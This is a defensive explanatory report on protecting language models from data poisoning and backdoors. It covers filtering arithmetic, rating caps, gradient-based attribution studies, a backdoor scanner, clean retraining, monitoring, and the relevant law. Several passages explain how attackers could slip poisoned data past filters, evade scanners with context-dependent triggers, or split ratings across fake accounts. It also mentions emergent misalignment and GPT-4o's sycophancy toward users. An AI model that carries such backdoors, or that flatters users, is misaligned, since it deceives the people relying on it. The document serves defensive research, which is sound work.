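| Recording where data came from | Records kept from the start | Files altered after collection, and everything from a source that turns out to be bad | Text that was false when its author published it |
| Filtering and removing duplicates | A cheap test for every document | Spam, gibberish, mass copies | Fluent, original falsehoods |
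| Capping each user's influence | A way to tell people apart | One person repeating the same rating | Many fake accounts, or a taste that honest users share |
| Tracing behaviour to training examples | The data, the parameters and samples of the behaviour | Examples that push the model towards that behaviour | Behaviour nobody has noticed |
| Scanning the finished model | The parameters | Backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed output | Triggers that depend on topic or context |
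| Further clean training | Clean data and computing time | Behaviour that the clean examples contradict | Behaviour they don't affect |
| Monitoring and rollback | Logs and a clean earlier version | Faults that show up in many conversations | Rare triggers and downloaded copies |

### Recording where data came from

A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Before training, a developer can find swapped files by comparing each file's current hash with the one that they or the dataset maker first recorded. Six of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now use this check.

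A hash can't show that a page's content was true. Thomas Germain's article about hot dogs came from his website, and its hash would have matched every time. For pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia's, the developer can reduce the risk by using a version that has stood for several days, which gives volunteers time to undo vandalism.

Records of training data are most useful once something has gone wrong. If the developer has noted who supplied each example, when it arrived and which models trained on it, they can use one bad answer from a contractor to find all the others. Records also help against subliminal learning, which a developer can't detect by reading the data. If they know that a stranger's model wrote a dataset, and that this model started from the same parameters as their own, they have a reason to leave the dataset out, however harmless it looks.

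### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into a collection of 200 million. A filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It removes about 247 poisoned documents and leaves two or three, but it also flags about 200,000 clean ones. The chance that a flagged document is poisoned is

$$\frac{250 \times 0.99}{250 \times 0.99 + 199{,}999{,}750 \times 0.001} \approx 0.0012$$

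or about one in 800.

Discarding everything the filter flags removes 0.1% of the collection. That loss is probably acceptable, since Olmo 3's ordinary filters removed about 85% of its web documents. But reviewing the 200,000 flagged documents by hand would take almost 17,000 hours if each takes five minutes to read, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The reviewers would read hundreds of harmless documents for every poisoned one, and they could easily miss a plausible false claim about a drug.

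Discarding flagged documents does little harm only if the false alarms are spread evenly. If half of them were in a language with 500,000 documents in the collection, that language would lose a fifth of its text. A developer can check for this by comparing how much the filter removes from each language and subject.

Two or three documents should be too few to install the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, since 100 were not enough. The attacker could plant more, but to have 250 left after this filter, they would need to get 25,000 past the earlier filters. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, that means trying about 19 million web pages instead of 190,000.

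The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know how the filter works. Someone with a copy of it can test drafts in private and publish only those that pass, in which case the 99% no longer applies. The rate also depends on what the attacker wants, because a fluent article praising a company looks like ordinary web text and is harder to spot than gibberish. Removing duplicates may also miss a thousand articles that make the same false claim in different words.

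Manual review is more practical for fine-tuning. In a set of 10,000 examples, the same filter would wrongly flag about ten, which one person could read in an hour. The harder problem is that the filter may miss car-maintenance advice with subtle mistakes.

### Capping one user's influence on ratings

A simple cap counts only a limited number of ratings from each account. A more selective one limits how far each person's ratings can move the parameters. If g_u is the sum of the gradients from user u's ratings, the developer can use

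$$g = \sum_u g_u \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_u \rVert}\right)$$

where ‖g_u‖ is the length of that user's total push and C is the most the developer allows.

Capping each user's total influence restricts a repetitive user more than a varied one. Suppose two people each submit 200 ratings, and each rating pushes the model with a strength of 1. An attacker who keeps rewarding the same falsehood pushes in one direction, for a total of 200. An honest user who rates answers about recipes, spreadsheets and holidays pushes in mostly unrelated directions, for a total of about √200, or 14. With the cap C set to 14, the honest user keeps almost all of their influence and the attacker loses 93% of theirs.

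The attacker can get around the cap by spreading the ratings over 15 accounts. The cap therefore works only as well as the service can tell people apart, and charging for accounts or checking identities makes it stronger. The cap can also penalise an honest specialist, such as a nurse who rates only medical answers, because their ratings look as concentrated as an attacker's.

No cap would have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy, which came partly from a preference that many users shared. Caps also give little protection on obscure subjects, where a few accounts may supply most of the ratings. A developer could ignore ratings on a subject until enough people have contributed them, but the model would then learn nothing from honest users who know about rare diseases or unusual software.

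### Tracing bad behaviour to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how an example affects the model, rather than checking its content as filters do, so it is useful when a harmless-looking set of answers causes bad behaviour. The developer takes the dot product of each training example's gradient and the gradient of a sample of the bad behaviour, the same calculation that helped to explain how harmless examples can weaken refusals. If the bad behaviour has the gradient (1, 0), an example with gradient (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8, so training on it makes the behaviour more likely. An example with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.6, so training on it makes the behaviour less likely. The developer then inspects the examples with the highest scores.

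Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used this method and a more exact one. The exact version estimates how a behaviour φ would change if example m counted slightly more in training:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m$$

Here w_m is the weight of the example, ℓ_m is its loss, and H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient of the whole training loss changes with the parameters. Its inverse shrinks the estimate in directions where the other training data strongly constrain the parameters. The full Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it. Plain similarity between gradients worked nearly as well.

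Their September study, from the research group EleutherAI, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. This produced emergent misalignment, with 45% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. To find the examples most responsible, they sampled harmful and harmless answers from the misaligned model and used the contrast between them as the target behaviour. They then removed a fifth of the training data and retrained, with 12 runs for each choice:

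| What they removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The scores therefore identified examples that mattered more than others, but removing them hardly solved the problem. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set, and the researchers had left 80% of it in place. A developer who finds a few influential examples from one contractor would do better to remove everything that contractor supplied.

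Paulo and colleagues also compared the influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. On a mixture of good and bad advice, they measured each method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). WildGuard reached 0.9998 and the influence scores 0.9171. WildGuard was therefore better at recognising this bad advice, but the influence scores were better at ranking the bad examples by how much damage they did.

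In October, *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the good and bad examples look alike. The study scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples from the original research on emergent misalignment by how closely each example's gradient matched those of harmful, non-coding answers from a misaligned model. The scores separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small, but only 0.604 for a Qwen coding model.

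Even with the model that gave the better result, the method would be a poor filter for rare poisoned examples. If the scores for secure and insecure code followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the secure examples would catch about 22% of the insecure ones with Mistral and 2.5% with Qwen. The result is stronger evidence of a connection inside the model between the insecure code and the harmful answers than of a developer's ability to find one bad example among thousands.

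Reddy and colleagues had more practical success with Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples. They used a small Qwen model with 600 million parameters to calculate the gradients, kept only a compressed version of each, and limited the calculation to the model's last four blocks of layers. Scoring the full set took about an hour on eight high-end processors. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched a collection of unsafe answers, then trained three models on the rest. For comparison, they had a language model remove the 20% it judged least safe from the text alone. The table shows how often an automated attack on the models' refusals succeeded:

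| Model | Full data | After the text filter | After the gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The paper's reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. For Qwen, the drop was from 47.7% to 37%, a little under 11 percentage points. General abilities stayed about the same. The removed examples included unusually many arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code, though the researchers don't claim that these features caused the harm.

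The two studies had different results on whether one model's scores work for another. Removing examples chosen using the small Qwen model's scores also helped Llama and Olmo, while Paulo and colleagues found that scores worked best on the model that had produced them. Rankings from different models had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and the correlation was sometimes negative on other subjects. Two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. The tasks may explain the difference. Picking the worst fifth of a varied collection requires only coarse distinctions, whereas Paulo and colleagues ranked examples that were all bad advice on the same subject.

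Attribution also needs samples of the behaviour being traced, so it can help a developer investigate a fault that users have reported, but not find a backdoor that has never been triggered.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't see its training data. In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in the model itself, without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it around the discovery that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

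1. **Draw out memorised text.** It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and picks out strings that keep recurring, which often include the trigger.
3. **Score the candidates.** It adds each string to ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
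4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each one, and reports a backdoor if the difference is large enough.

The score for a candidate x is an average over a set of test questions p:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A true trigger should make all three terms low. L_attn is low when the model gives the candidate little attention while processing the rest of the question, as expected for a trigger because backdoored models tend to process triggers separately. L_ent is low when the model's next-word predictions become unusually certain, and L_div is low when its normal answer has become unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weights of the terms.

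The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants only the full trigger to work, and it gives the scanner more chances to succeed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, of which they had made 45 themselves. They used the fixed-phrase and insecure-code backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*.

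| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two models made by other people | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
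| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors, or 87.8%, and five of the six that inserted insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. On a site with 700,000 language models, even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 7,000.

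The detection rates also cover a narrow range of backdoors. The paper mainly considers fixed triggers and leaves out those that vary or depend on context. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so the scanner would no longer benefit from finding part of it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. The company hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. All the test backdoors came from fine-tuning, and a model might memorise poisoned text less strongly if it came from a few hundred web pages in a huge pretraining set.

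Later work suggests that Microsoft's scanner could miss subtler backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to this trigger, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. This tested the idea that models reveal memorised triggers unprompted, not Microsoft's complete scanner. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes another harmless test model, which answers questions as usual after its trigger but adds a fact about whales. A trigger like that would probably change the model's certainty much less than one that makes it repeat a single phrase.

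In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover backdoor triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They started out knowing what the backdoor did. Their methods found the triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Further clean training

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further on clean examples. In experiments, this worked only some of the time, because those examples don't contain the trigger.

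Latent adversarial training tries to get around this by disturbing the model's internal activations instead of searching for the right input. If h is the list of activations for a request, the developer looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \; L_{\text{good}}(h + \delta;\, \theta)$$

The inner step finds the small disturbance δ that does most to stop the model from giving a good answer, and the outer step trains the model to give the good answer anyway. Any trigger has to act through the activations, so a disturbance may imitate its effect even when nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a version aimed at a particular kind of bad behaviour improved backdoor removal in the models tested. This version may still miss a backdoor whose effect needs a disturbance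 larger than ε or whose behaviour the developer hasn't thought to target.

Deleting the parts of a model that respond to a trigger may also leave the backdoor working, because the features that best detect the trigger do not necessarily control the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered requests almost perfectly, yet changing them did not necessarily change the output. Other features did control the switch, and removing them could suppress it.

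A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that any of these repairs worked, so training on clean data makes most sense when it is cheap and there are other reasons to suspect the model. If the developer knows which examples were bad, it is safer to retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them.

### Monitoring and rollback

Real use can reveal faults that no test covered, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI could roll back that update quickly because the fault appeared in many conversations and the company still had a good earlier version.

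Rare faults are much harder to see. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, a backdoor activates in one in a million of them, and staff review a random 1%. The backdoor activates ten times a day, but reviewers will see it only about once every ten days. An automatic monitor could check every conversation, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones a day.

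A probe is a monitor that calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations and raises an alarm when the result is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of them were built from general examples that didn't contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor. This seriously limits their use before release, but after release users supply the prompts. However, the tested models were built with known backdoors, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee a manageable number of false alarms across millions of conversations.

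Monitoring can also include regular tests in settings that resemble the fine-tuning data, since general questions may no longer reveal bad behaviour after later training on good data. If the developer releases a new version gradually, starting with 1% of users, and compares their conversations with everyone else's, a common fault will harm far fewer people before someone notices it.

Rollback requires a clean version of the model, which is harder to find when the poison entered during pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first will appear on average 1/251 of the way through, or about four and a half hours into a 47-day run like Olmo 3's. The developer might not have to go back that far, because Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, and the model would reach the hundredth about 40% of the way through. Restarting from that point would still mean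 repeating about four weeks of training.

Developers also can't roll back copies of a model that people have downloaded, so precautions before release, including attempts to make the model resist retraining, matter more for open-weight models.

### Official guidance and law

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks on AI. It separates systems that make predictions from those that generate content, and attacks during training from attacks on a model in use. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* lists poisoning under both types of system, and lists prompt injection (planting instructions in text a model will read) under generative systems. The NIST report doesn't impose duties on anyone, but Vassilev and colleagues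 intend its terms to serve as a common language for later standards.

Two months later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published a joint information sheet, *AI Data Security* (2025). JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* summarises its three main concerns as weaknesses in the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and data drift, which occurs when the data a system receives gradually stop resembling its training data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice, but doesn't require them to follow it.

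The European Union's AI Act creates duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit. Article 10 requires providers to manage their training data, including how they collected it and where it came from. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into them. Neither article sets a detection rate, so a provider could satisfy the law and still miss a well-made backdoor.

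These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk just because millions of people use it, so Articles 10 and 15 would cover most of the models in these experiments only if someone built them into a high-risk system.
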